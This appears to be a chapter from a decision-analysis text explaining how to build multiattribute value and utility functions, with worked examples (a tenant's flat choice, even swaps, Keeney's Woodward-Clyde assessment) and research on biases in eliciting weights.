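The tenant's midvalue for the commute came from comparing two amounts of rent. Most analysts leave out the other attribute and ask directly which level gives half of the total improvement. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) shows that this shortcut can produce the wrong curve even if preferential independence holds throughout. The paper grew out of a disagreement over a 1998 study that used 134 attributes to score 43 system concepts for the US Air Force. Smith thought preferential independence was enough to justify the study's additive model. Dyer answered that it guarantees an additive function exists, but not that analysts will find it by asking the usual questions.

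Their example concerns a person's remaining life. Let q be quality of health, from 0.2 to 1, where 1 is perfect health. Let l be the number of years lived, up to 50, and c the amount consumed each year. The person's true value function, which the analyst doesn't know, is

v = q × √l × u(c),

where u is positive and increases with c. The trade-off between any two of these attributes doesn't depend on the third, because the third only multiplies both sides of a comparison by the same number. Taking logarithms leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the product into a sum, ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c). (Smith and Dyer let l start at zero, where the logarithm is undefined, so the range really has to begin slightly higher.)

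The analyst now asks for the midvalue of q between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.60, because v rises in proportion to q and 0.60 is halfway. But the careful definition asks for a level m and a number of years δ that satisfy two indifferences, with consumption held fixed:

(0.2, 50 years) ~ (m, 50 − δ years) and (m, 50 years) ~ (1, 50 − δ years).

With the true value function, these become 0.2√50 = m√(50 − δ) and m√50 = √(50 − δ). Substituting the second into the first gives m² = 0.2, so m is about 0.447 and δ is 40 years. Starting from 45 years instead of 50 changes δ to 36 but leaves m the same.

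If the person answers in the natural way for all three attributes, the analyst gets λ₁q + λ₂√l + λ₃u(c), which adds quantities that should be multiplied. This model can rank outcomes incorrectly. Suppose lifespans run from 2 to 50 years. Moving either q or l from worst to best multiplies the true value by five, so the person would be indifferent between the two swings and the analyst would give them equal weights. With the weight split between these two attributes and consumption held fixed, the model gives 0.50 to two years in perfect health and 0.44 to eighteen years at quality 0.5. By the true function, the eighteen years are worth 1.5 times as much as the two years in perfect health.

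The careful question is hard to answer because the person must find two unknowns on two indifference curves at once. It is easier when the other attribute is money, because the analyst can propose a level and compare the two payments, as with the tenant. Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the trade-off version, described in Keeney and Raiffa's book, and suspect that even its participants may have ignored the other attribute.

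### Strength of preference

Someone who answers 0.60 is comparing the sizes of two improvements. A value function that represents both such comparisons and the ranking is called *measurable*. For such a function v, going from b to a is at least as big an improvement as going from d to c exactly when v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(c) − v(d). Smith and Dyer use the example of a doctor who rates five cities for a first academic job: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. These ratings imply that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. The idea goes back at least to 1926, when the economist Ragnar Frisch gave a definition equivalent to the one used in *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2023).

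The shortcut works if the preferences also satisfy *difference independence*, which means that an improvement in one attribute is equally large whatever the levels of the others. Only one attribute has to pass this test. Together with preferential independence and a basic consistency requirement (a better outcome is always a bigger improvement on a given worse one), that guarantees an additive function that is also measurable. The health example fails the test because going from quality 0.2 to 1 is five times as big an improvement for someone with 50 years to live as for someone with 2. A weaker condition requires only that the order of the improvements stay the same, and it allows either an additive or a multiplicative function. The analyst can also look for new attributes that restore difference independence.

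Some economists and decision theorists doubt that strength of preference means anything. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare two improvements in this way, he would ask what the question meant. A choice between Boston and Chicago shows which one the doctor prefers, but no choice, real or hypothetical, shows that one improvement is bigger than another. If the aim is to help people choose, it also isn't obvious why they should have to make such judgements.

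Smith replied by expressing the value of each attribute in money. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between a job paying $100,000 in Los Angeles and an equally prestigious one paying $120,000 in Ann Arbor, with both salaries adjusted for living costs. Los Angeles is then worth $20,000 more to the doctor than Ann Arbor, a figure based on a choice between jobs. If this difference doesn't depend on the job's prestige or salary, the analyst can value a job by adding its salary, a dollar amount for location and a dollar amount for prestige.

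Dyer pointed out that requiring the $20,000 to be the same at every salary brings back difference independence in another form. It also forces value to rise in a straight line with money. A doctor who would pay more to live in San Francisco on a higher salary violates this requirement. Dollar amounts work for the tenant, whose curve for rent was straight, but they won't work for everyone. Some public decisions also have no suitable money attribute, because the experts who judge the effects are far removed from the people who pay.

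Dyer's other reply was that people are willing to compare improvements, which suggests the idea means something to them. This is weaker evidence, because in the health example a willing and honest answer of 0.60 misleads the analyst. Smith and Dyer end up agreeing that analysts should test difference independence as well as preferential independence. If difference independence fails, the trade-off version of the midvalue question still gives the right additive curve.

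### Even swaps

A person with only a few options can avoid curves and weights altogether. John Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa set out the method in *Even swaps*, an article from 1998. The consultant choosing among five offices, whom the course slides *Making Decisions* call Alan, starts from this table:

| Office | Commute (minutes) | Clients nearby | Services | Size (sq. ft) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
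| Parkway | 45 | 50% | A | 800 | $1,850 |
| Lombard | 25 | 80% | B | 700 | $1,700 |
| Baranov | 20 | 70% | C | 500 | $1,500 |
| Montana | 25 | 85% | A | 950 | $1,900 |
| Pierpoint | 30 | 75% | C | 700 | $1,750 |

Lombard is at least as good as Pierpoint on every attribute, so Alan drops Pierpoint. Parkway's only advantage over Montana is that it costs $50 less. Alan thinks this doesn't make up for the longer commute, smaller size and poorer access for clients, so he drops Parkway too.

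Alan then changes the remaining three offices on paper, each time replacing an office with a hypothetical one he considers equally good. Baranov's commute is five minutes shorter than the other two. Alan would accept a 25-minute commute there if 78 percent of clients were nearby instead of 70. After that swap, the three commutes are equal and he can ignore them. He would pay $250 more to raise Baranov's services from C to B, and would accept B services instead of A at Montana if it cost $100 less. Baranov now costs $1,750 and Montana $1,800, and all three offices have B services. Lombard beats the altered Baranov on clients, size and cost, so Alan eliminates Baranov.

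Two offices are left, Lombard and Montana. Alan would pay $250 more for Lombard if it had 950 square feet, the same as Montana. At that size, Lombard would cost $1,950 and have 80 percent of clients nearby, while the altered Montana costs $1,800 and has 85 percent. Alan should therefore rent Montana, which is cheaper and has more clients nearby.

The argument relies on transitivity, because each altered office stands in for the original. But it doesn't require the trade-off between two attributes to be the same for every office, since each question concerns one office with its other features held fixed. If the value of extra space depended on the services, that would rule out an additive function, but Alan could still answer correctly as long as more space was always better.

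### What the answers can identify

If the curves in an additive function consist of straight segments that meet at known points, the analyst can work out in advance how many answers are needed. The tenant's three curves have four segments each, which makes twelve slopes. One can serve as the unit, leaving eleven to find. Each answer to a *matching question*, which asks for the level that would make two options equally good, gives one linear equation in the slopes. Eleven well-chosen answers are enough if the tenant makes no mistakes.

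*Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène et al., 2026) proves that a finite number of matching questions is enough to identify two people's value functions, even when both answer each question and the analyst doesn't know who gave which answer. In the paper's example, a long-distance driver and a commuter each say how much they would pay for a car with a range of 400 kilometres if one with a range of 200 kilometres costs €30,000. The analyst receives the answers €34,000 and €43,000 without names.

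Each question doubles the number of ways to assign the answers to the two people, so ten questions could leave 1,024 possibilities. Auriau and colleagues avoid this by asking some questions within a single pair of segments and others that span neighbouring segments. Suppose each euro is worth the same to a buyer at any price, and the two people's answers are €2,000 and €6,000 for a first extra 100 kilometres, and €1,000 and €3,000 for the next 100. If the same person gave both of the lower answers, the two would pay €3,000 and €9,000 for the whole 200 kilometres. If each person gave one of the lower answers, they would pay €5,000 and €7,000. A single question about the whole distance therefore shows which answers came from the same person.

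The proof covers only two people who have additive preferences, whose curves bend at known points, and who answer without error. Auriau and colleagues leave larger groups and curves of arbitrary shape as open problems.

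## Building a utility function when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose the tenant learns that a planned tram line would cut the commute from the Suburb flat from 51 minutes to 10, and thinks the line has a 30 percent chance of opening. The tenant's value function gives the flat 0.5625 without the tram and 0.7875 with it. The weighted average is 0.63, slightly more than Riverside's 0.625, but this doesn't show that Suburb is the better choice. Another value function with the same ranking could reverse the result, as with the numbers for the four dinners and their squares. Keeney found the same fault in the objectives that Woodward-Clyde drew up in 1972. The planning committee had built a value function, so it couldn't use the numbers to compare policies with uncertain results.

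The tenant needs a utility function instead. If there are only a few outcomes, the analyst can ask the tenant for an indifference probability for each one, as with the diner. If there are thousands, the analyst again has to look for independence.

### Utility independence

An attribute X is *utility independent* of Y if the person's ranking of lotteries over X, with Y held fixed, doesn't depend on the level of Y. In Keeney's example, one policy would kill half the fish in a stream, and another has an even chance of killing all of them or none. He expects most people would choose the certain loss of half. If fish are utility independent of cost, anyone who makes that choice when both policies are cheap also makes it when both are expensive.

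A sure outcome is a lottery with only one possible result, so if X is utility independent of Y, it is also preferentially independent of Y. The reverse doesn't hold. Take someone with these utilities for health and money:

| | $0 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Poor health | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

More money is better in both rows and good health is better in every column, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other. In good health, this person prefers $50,000 for certain (utility 0.75) to an even chance of $0 or $100,000 (expected utility 0.70). In poor health, they prefer the gamble (0.15 against 0.10), perhaps because an operation costs $100,000 and $50,000 wouldn't pay for it. Money is therefore not utility independent of health. Health is utility independent of money, because it has only two levels and a higher chance of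 good health is better at every level of money. Utility independence, like preferential independence, can therefore hold in one direction only.

The usual test for utility independence uses *certainty equivalents*. The certainty equivalent of a lottery over X is the sure level of X that the person finds just as good. If X is utility independent of Y, these certainty equivalents stay the same whatever level Y is fixed at. In 1971 Keeney first stated the idea using John Pratt's measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, and called X *risk independent* of Y if this measure doesn't vary with Y. He then switched to defining it with lotteries, because that definition also covers attributes without a smooth numerical scale and whole groups of attributes.

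### The formula for two attributes

If X and Y are each utility independent of the other, two curves and two numbers determine the whole utility function. Let x⁰ and x* be the worst and best levels of X, and y⁰ and y* those of Y. Set u(x⁰, y⁰) = 0 and u(x*, y*) = 1, and write k₁ for u(x*, y⁰) and k₂ for u(x⁰, y*). Let u₁ be the utility curve for X when Y is at its worst level, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let u₂ be the curve for Y when X is at its worst level, rescaled the same way. Then u(x, y⁰) = k₁u₁(x) and u(x⁰, y) = k₂u₂(y).

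1. For any fixed y, the person ranks lotteries over X as u₁ does. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their unit and zero, so u(x, y) = a(y) + b(y)u₁(x), with b(y) positive.
2. At x = x⁰ the curve u₁ is 0, so a(y) = u(x⁰, y) = k₂u₂(y).
3. At x = x* the curve u₁ is 1, so b(y) = u(x*, y) − k₂u₂(y).
4. Y is utility independent of X, so u(x*, y) = c + d·u₂(y) for some constants c and d. Setting y = y⁰ gives c = k₁, and setting y = y* gives c + d = 1. Hence u(x*, y) = k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂(y).
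5. Substituting this into the expression for b(y) gives b(y) = k₁ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₂(y).
6. Substituting a(y) and b(y) into the first equation gives

u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x)u₂(y).

For his doctoral work, Keeney used this result with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. One attribute was the percentage of requested blood that the hospital didn't have in stock, and the other was the percentage of blood that went unused within its legal lifetime of 21 days. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but the questioning went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

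### What the interaction term means

The last term in the formula makes the gain from improving one attribute depend on the level of the other. Raising X from worst to best adds k₁ to utility if Y is at its worst level, and 1 − k₂ if Y is at its best.

Suppose a patient cares about length of life and freedom from pain, with k₁ = 0.5 for a long life in pain and k₂ = 0.3 for a short life without pain. A long life adds 0.5 if the patient is in pain and 0.7 if not, so the two attributes are *complements*. One treatment offers an even chance of a long life without pain or a short life in pain, for an expected utility of 0.5. Another offers an even chance of a long life in pain or a short life without pain, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. The patient prefers the first treatment, although both give a 50 percent chance of a long life and a 50 percent chance of no pain, because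 it is the one in which the good results occur together.

Now suppose a couple are both looking for work, and the attributes are their two salaries. Either salary alone would cover most of what they need, so k₁ = 0.7 and k₂ = 0.6. An employer who is equally likely to hire both or neither gives them an expected utility of 0.5. An employer who is certain to hire exactly one of them, with an equal chance of each, gives them 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. The couple prefer the second employer because the salaries are *substitutes* and the interaction term is negative (1 − 0.7 − 0.6 = −0.3).

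The same test works at intermediate levels. For any levels x₁ and x₂ of X and y₁ and y₂ of Y, the formula gives

u(x₁, y₁) + u(x₂, y₂) − u(x₁, y₂) − u(x₂, y₁) = (1 − k₁ − k₂)[u₁(x₂) − u₁(x₁)][u₂(y₂) − u₂(y₁)].

If x₂ is better than x₁ and y₂ is better than y₁, both square brackets are positive, so the preference depends only on the sign of 1 − k₁ − k₂. Someone who prefers to take the good results together at one pair of levels should therefore prefer to do so at every other pair. If their preference reverses, at least one of the two utility independence conditions is false.

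*Multivariate risk aversion* is a dislike of lotteries that put the good results together. *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* compares three forms of utility function and shows that only the form with a negative interaction has this property. Multivariate risk aversion is separate from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns one attribute at a time. The couple could be indifferent to risk in each salary alone and still prefer the employer who will certainly hire one of them.

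*Additive independence* holds when the person is always indifferent between two such lotteries. Their preferences then depend only on each attribute's separate probability distribution, not on whether the attributes rise and fall together. The interaction term disappears, so k₁ + k₂ = 1 and u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂. This condition is much stronger than those for an additive value function, which don't involve lotteries.

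The interaction term also affects how much the analyst must know about the probabilities. Keeney showed that if the two attributes vary independently, the analyst can replace each uncertain attribute with its certainty equivalent and evaluate u once. If they are correlated, the analyst needs their joint distribution to average u₁u₂, unless the interaction term is zero.

### Three or more attributes

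With more attributes, the analyst can assume different amounts of independence. Suppose that each attribute on its own is utility independent of all the others. The utility function is then *multilinear*, which for three attributes means

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

The constants are calculated from the utilities of the *corners*, the outcomes in which every attribute is at its best or worst level. For example, k₁₂ is the utility of having the first two attributes at their best and the third at its worst, minus k₁ and k₂. With three attributes there are eight corners. The scale fixes the utilities of two of them at 0 and 1, so the person has to judge the other six.

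An early study by Yntema and Klem, which Keeney summarises, used this form to measure how safe it is to land an aircraft. They questioned twenty experienced US Air Force pilots about cloud ceilings from 100 to 5,000 feet, visibility from a quarter of a mile to five miles, and 15 to 250 gallons of fuel left at touchdown. Each pilot then chose the safer situation in each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem found that the utility functions matched these choices satisfactorily. The test used situations known for certain, so it checked the functions' rankings but not how well they handled risk.

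The number of corners doubles with each new attribute, so ten attributes have 1,024. The stronger condition of *mutual utility independence* avoids most of this work. It requires every group of attributes, not just every single one, to be utility independent of the rest. The utility function must then be either additive or *multiplicative*:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Each kᵢ is again the utility of having attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. The analyst doesn't ask about K, because the other constants determine it. When every attribute is at its best, u and all the uᵢ equal 1. With k₁ = 0.4, k₂ = 0.3 and k₃ = 0.2, this gives

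1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)(1 + 0.3K)(1 + 0.2K) = 1 + 0.9K + 0.26K² + 0.024K³.

Subtracting 1 + K from both sides and dividing by K leaves 0.024K² + 0.26K − 0.1 = 0. The roots are about 0.37 and −11.2. K must be greater than −1, so K ≈ 0.37. The outcome with the first two attributes at their best and the third at its worst has a utility of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.37 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.74.

K has the same sign as the interaction between any two attributes. If the kᵢ sum to less than 1, as here, K is positive and the attributes are complements. If they sum to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes. If they sum to exactly 1, the additive form applies. With two attributes, multiplying out the brackets gives the earlier formula, with K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂).

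All three forms need one curve for each attribute. They differ in how many constants the person has to supply:

| Condition | Form | Free constants | With 3 attributes | With 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attribute is utility independent of the rest | Multilinear | 2ⁿ − 2 | 6 | 1,022 |
| Mutual utility independence | Multiplicative or additive | n | 3 | 10 |
| Additive independence | Additive | n − 1 | 2 | 9 |

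Keeney proved in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) that an analyst with n attributes, where n is at least three, can establish mutual utility independence with n checks instead of checking every group of attributes. Of these, n − 1 are the pairwise checks that justify an additive value function. The last is whether the attribute common to all the pairs is utility independent of the rest.

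The multiplicative form needs fewer scaling constants than the multilinear form, but it requires every pair of attributes to interact in the same direction, because the interaction between attributes i and j is Kkᵢkⱼ. Suppose the couple looking for work also care about their free time. Their two salaries are substitutes, but a salary and free time may be complements, because money is more enjoyable with time to spend it. The multilinear form can represent both interactions, but the multiplicative form can't, because it has only one K.

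The formulas can also fail outside the ranges that the analyst set. In the patient's utility function, u₂ is multiplied by 0.3 + 0.2u₁. If someone extended the scale to lives so short that u₁ fell below −1.5, this multiplier would be negative, and utility would fall as freedom from pain increased. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves more generally that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either preferences over some attribute reverse somewhere or the function is additive.

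### Asking the questions at Woodward-Clyde

Keeney and Keshavan Nair followed the whole procedure in their work at Woodward-Clyde. They had already accepted preferential independence for the ten final attributes, so once they confirmed that retained earnings were utility independent of the other nine, only the additive and multiplicative forms remained. They also tested some other attributes for utility independence as a check.

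Next came a curve for each attribute. Retained earnings ran from 0 to 8 percent of fees. For each of several lotteries with two equally likely results, Nair named the certain level that would be just as good:

| Equally likely results | Certainty equivalent | Its utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 8% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0% or 2% | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| 2% or 8% | 4% | 0.75 |
| 4% or 8% | 5.5% | 0.875 |

Nair was strongly averse to risk here, since the first lottery averages 4 percent and he would have accepted a certain 2 percent instead. As a check, he said that 4 percent for certain was as good as a 75 percent chance of 8 percent and a 25 percent chance of nothing. This also gives 4 percent a utility of 0.75, so his answers are consistent.

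The utility curve for formal training rises and then falls. The firm's ideal average of 2.1 on the degree scale has a utility of 1, and both 1.5 and 2.5 have a utility of 0. Nair was indifferent between 1.7 for certain and an even chance of 1.5 or 2.1, so 1.7 has a utility of 0.5. The method only requires that the person can compare the lotteries, so it also works when more isn't always better.

To find the constants, Nair imagined the firm at its worst on every attribute and chose the one he would most like to raise to its best. He picked retained earnings first, then formal training, and ranked the rest the same way. He then answered nine trade-off questions. For example, he judged that retained earnings of 3 percent with no growth in the retirement plan would be as good as 30 percent growth in the plan with no retained earnings. On the curve for retained earnings, 3 percent has a utility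 of 0.66, so the constant for the retirement plan is 0.66 times the one for retained earnings.

These answers fix only the ratios of the constants. To find their size, Nair had to answer what Keeney calls a difficult question. He had to choose between retained earnings at 8 percent with the other nine attributes at their worst, and a lottery that would put all ten attributes at their best with probability π or all at their worst otherwise. He was indifferent at π = 0.67, so the constant for retained earnings is 0.67 and the one for the retirement plan is about 0.44. The ten constants sum to 4.505, and K is close to its lower limit of −1.

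Such a low K means that the attributes are strong substitutes (Keeney calls this complementarity, though economists normally use that word for the opposite case). The committee explained that a firm with high retained earnings could use them to take care of the other objectives. This depends on the period the attributes cover. Nair's probability was 0.75 when they described a single year, because the firm could make up for a bad year in the next. It fell to 0.67 when they described averages over three years.

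Since all ten constants depend on that one probability, Keeney and Nair tried other values and worked out what each would imply about two further choices. One was between a firm with a utility of 0.5 on every attribute and a lottery between the best and worst results on everything. Nair kept his original answer after seeing the results. A rough calculation gives this firm a utility of about 0.92 if the ten constants are equal and their sum is unchanged. Nair would then have to prefer the firm to a 90 percent chance of the best result on everything and a 10 percent chance of the worst. Most people would find it easier to say whether they agree with that preference than whether 0.67 is the right probability.

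### Adding a risk attitude to a value function

The analyst can also start from the value function V and assess a single utility curve, U_V, over its values. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, writes this as U(x, y) = U_V(V(x, y)), where V represents the trade-offs between x and y, and U_V represents the attitude to risk.

The tenant already has a value function v, so the analyst asks what guaranteed rent would be as good as an even chance of paying $800 or $1,600. The tenant says $1,300, $100 more than the average, and gives the same answer whether the commute is long or short and whether the flat is small or large. Rent is therefore utility independent of the other two attributes.

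This answer severely limits the shape of the curve over value. A shorter commute or a bigger flat adds a constant to v. If the tenant ranks rent lotteries the same way after any such shift, the curve must keep its shape when shifted along the scale, and only straight lines and exponential curves do this. A straight line makes the utility function additive, while an exponential curve makes it multiplicative by turning the sum of values into a product. Mutual utility independence therefore allows only additive and multiplicative utility functions.

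The tenant is averse to risk, so the curve is exponential:

u = (1 − e^(−γv)) / (1 − e^(−γ)).

The answer of $1,300 gives γ ≈ 2.1. Suburb, with its 30 percent chance of a tram, then has an expected utility of 0.829, and Riverside has 0.833. The tenant should still take Riverside, although Suburb has the higher average value.

The weights in the value function are different from the constants in the utility function:

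| | Rent | Commute | Floor area | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the value function | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Constant in the utility function | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 1.66 |

A flat with the lowest rent and the worst of everything else has a value of 0.5, but the tenant would give it up only for a lottery with at least a 74 percent chance of the best possible flat. K is e^(−γ) − 1, or about −0.88, and is negative whenever γ is positive. This fits the result in *Decomposing the Cross Derivatives of a Multiattribute Utility Function into Risk Attitude* (2011) that, with an additive value function, a person is multivariate risk averse exactly when they are risk averse over value. With other value functions, a person can have one kind of risk aversion without the other.

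Under these independence conditions, both methods need the same number of judgements. Asking about lotteries directly requires n curves and n constants, while deriving utility from the value function requires n curves, n − 1 free weights and one number for risk. The second method replaces nearly all the lottery questions with questions about sure outcomes, which most people probably find easier. Using both methods provides a check. For example, the tenant's value function and γ together imply that an even chance of a 10-minute or 60-minute commute is as good as a certain commute of about 43 minutes. If the tenant says 35 minutes instead, either one of the answers is mistaken or an independence condition is false.

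A utility curve over value doesn't require utility independence. Abbas gives the example V = xy^η, where x is consumption in dollars, y is health on a scale from 0 to 1, and η controls the trade-off between them. If the curve over V is exponential with risk aversion γ, risk aversion towards money is γy^η, which falls as health gets worse. So money isn't utility independent of health, but the analyst still needs only a value function and one curve.

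Abbas points out that V and U_V together determine the risk attitude towards every attribute, so the analyst can't adjust the curve for health to match the patient's answers about health lotteries. Any mistake in the value function also carries over into the utility function, including the one that Smith and Dyer found in the usual midvalue question. The lotteries also have to be over something people can picture, so Abbas recommends measuring value in money where possible.

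### When utility independence fails

One remedy is to change the attributes. If the couple looking for work care only about what they can spend together, they can replace the two salaries with household income, and the shape of a single utility curve then accounts for the interaction between the salaries. Like the changes to attributes under certainty, this works only if the new attribute captures everything they care about, so it fails if each of them also values having a job.

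If utility independence holds in one direction only, much of the derivation survives. Its first three steps used only the assumption that X is utility independent of Y, and they give

u(x, y) = u(x⁰, y)[1 − u₁(x)] + u(x*, y)u₁(x).

The analyst needs one curve for X and two for Y, one with X at its worst and one with X at its best. Farquhar's *A Fractional Hypercube Decomposition Theorem for Multiattribute Utility Functions* derives a family of forms from weaker conditions. Some of these forms have interaction terms that don't split into a product of single-attribute curves, so they can represent preferences that the multilinear form can't.

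Abbas and David Bell developed a weaker condition, *one-switch independence*, that people may find natural. It allows the preference between two lotteries over X to switch at most once as Y increases. A house buyer might choose the safer of two houses when short of money, switch to the riskier but possibly better one when rich, and never switch back. The analyst then needs two curves for X, one at each end of the range of Y, and a third function that describes how the person moves from one curve to the other as Y changes.

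With no independence to rely on, the analyst can assess a separate curve for one attribute at each of several levels of another and interpolate between them. Or the person may be able to say how the curve changes. In an example from Abbas, a cancer patient choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy cares about consumption x, from $0 to $1 million, and quality of life y, from 0 to 1. The outcome is as bad as possible if either is at zero. At full quality of life, the patient is neutral about financial risk. The patient is averse to risk in quality of life, and more so when poor, which gives

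u(x, y) = x(1 − e^(−γy)) / (1 − e^(−γ)), with γ = 1/(0.3 + x).

At full quality of life, the patient is indifferent between $500,000 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $1 million. At half quality, the certain amount has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble 0.30, so the patient prefers the certain amount. If utility were the product of two fixed curves, one for money and one for quality of life, the patient would have the same attitude to financial risk in both cases.

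Conditional questions of this kind can also expose inconsistent answers. *The Multiattribute Utility Tree* arranges them as a sequence of two-way gambles, one attribute after another, and calculates the utility of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the results. The analyst can repeat the exercise with the attributes in a different order, which should give the same utility if the answers are consistent.

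These methods become laborious as attributes are added, because a curve that depends on several other attributes is almost as hard to assess as the whole function. Keeney considered the additive and multiplicative forms the only practical ones for four or more attributes. If the conditions hold only roughly, he suggested using these forms as approximations or fitting different forms to separate parts of the range.

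The error from such an approximation depends on how badly independence fails. Abbas compared the choices implied by the multiplicative form with those implied by a family of utility functions in which the attributes depend on one another, and found that about 25 percent of the choices could be wrong, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. That is a high error rate for a method that requires so much questioning, but the figure applies to one family of functions and counts every mistake equally, even though a wrong choice between two nearly equal options does the person little harm.

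## Errors in trade-off answers, and the method in public decisions

An analyst turns a person's answers into weights and curves, so a distorted answer distorts the model. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for distortions by asking people about the same preference in two ways that should produce consistent answers.

### Weights that barely respond to the range

An attribute's weight should shrink when its range does, as it did for the tenant's rent. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) tested whether people make this adjustment. College students rated the importance of attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, then rated them again after the researchers changed the alternatives. The weights hardly changed. One explanation was that the students already had plausible ranges in mind, such as typical rents, and saw no reason to revise their weights when the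 list changed.

In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) measured how much people adjusted their weights when an attribute's range changed. On an index where 1 means the full change that theory requires and 0 means none, scores ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. The study also found evidence against the idea that people judge importance against a range of their own, because weights based on that intuitive range were no better than the others. Other results on sensitivity to range vary. Goldstein (1990) reported fairly high sensitivity, while Beattie and Baron (1991) found none in five of six experiments.

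When the rent range narrows from $800 to $500, the tenant's weight on rent should fall from 800 to 500, with the other two weights at 480 and 320. If the tenant makes only a third of that adjustment, to 700, Suburb scores 0.600 and Riverside 0.587, so the tenant wrongly chooses Suburb.

The usual correction is to name both ends of the range instead of asking about importance. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct ratings of importance with swing and trade-off questions in two experiments. Direct ratings did not change with the range. Across the experiments the index ran from 0.12 to 0.78, so the better questions reduced the error without removing it. Trade-off answers have the advantage that the analyst can calculate the weight for any rent range from them, because the tenant's statement that a 10-minute commute is worth $480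 doesn't mention the range.

Analysts can also ask people to judge whole options, then infer the weights by regression. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias with a regression procedure than with direct ratios.

In trade-off questions, the analyst often has to propose a first figure, which can influence the answer. In an experiment with 320 people, the starting point in midvalue splitting changed the value curves and the total values of the options. An analyst can check for this effect by repeating a question and starting from the opposite end of the range.

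### Objectives that gain weight when split

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988), Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt gave people the same three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective more total weight when it was described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, but not with those that relied on judgements of whole options.

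*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) explains the bias by assuming that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough from them. Suppose a city official choosing an ambulance plan would, on full reflection, give health a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3, but moves only halfway from equal weights to these. With two objectives, the official starts from 0.5 each and ends at 0.6 for health and 0.4 for cost. If the analyst splits cost into vehicles, wages and fuel, each worth 0.1 on reflection, the official starts from 0.25 for each of the four items. Health ends at 0.475 and the three costs together at 0.525, so cost now outweighs health even though the weights the official would give on reflection haven't changed.

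The two answers contain enough information to undo the bias in this example. Let h be the considered weight of health and a the fraction of the way that the official moves. Then

0.5(1 − a) + ah = 0.600 and 0.25(1 − a) + ah = 0.475.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.25(1 − a) = 0.125, so a = 0.5 and h = 0.7. Jacobi and Hobbs fitted a model of this kind to weights given by employees of an electric utility. Each employee twice weighted the environmental and economic effects of ways to expand the system, once with a flat list and once with a hierarchy. Jacobi and Hobbs found a bias consistent with their explanation and estimated how much value the utility would lose by using the uncorrected weights. But the correction relies on the model of how people err, and the employees' true weights are unknown.

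Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object to much of the earlier evidence because it rests on group averages, which tend towards equal weights whatever weights individuals give. If half the officials give health a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the average is 0.5, but no official's weights are close to equal. To find out whether a particular person shows the bias, an analyst therefore needs two sets of weights from that person, as in the study of utility employees.

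*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* suggests another cause, which is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes rather than how strongly they prefer one to another. An official who gives health 100 points and cost 60 has weights of 0.625 and 0.375. If cost is split into vehicles and wages, the same official might give them 60 and 50, because both still rank below health. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then cuts health to 0.48. A simple check is to ask the official to compare a combined improvement in all the costs with an improvement in health.

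### The same utility from two questions

Utility questions about lotteries have a similar problem. Suppose someone gives $400 as the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, so $400 has a utility of 0.5. In a later probability-equivalent question, the analyst asks what chance of winning $1,000 would be as good as a sure $400. The person should say 50 percent to be consistent, but if they say 60 percent, they have given the same $400 a utility of 0.6.

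Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this test in four experiments, with gains and losses and with the questions in either order. Probability equivalents gave systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalents. People who misjudge or distort probabilities in a fixed way should still pass the test, because both questions describe the same two options. Theories that replace expected utility by transforming the probabilities therefore don't explain the failure.

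Errors of this size can change which option ranks first. The tenant's certainty equivalent of $1,300 for rent put Riverside only just ahead of Suburb with its possible tram. An answer below about $1,250 would have put Suburb first.

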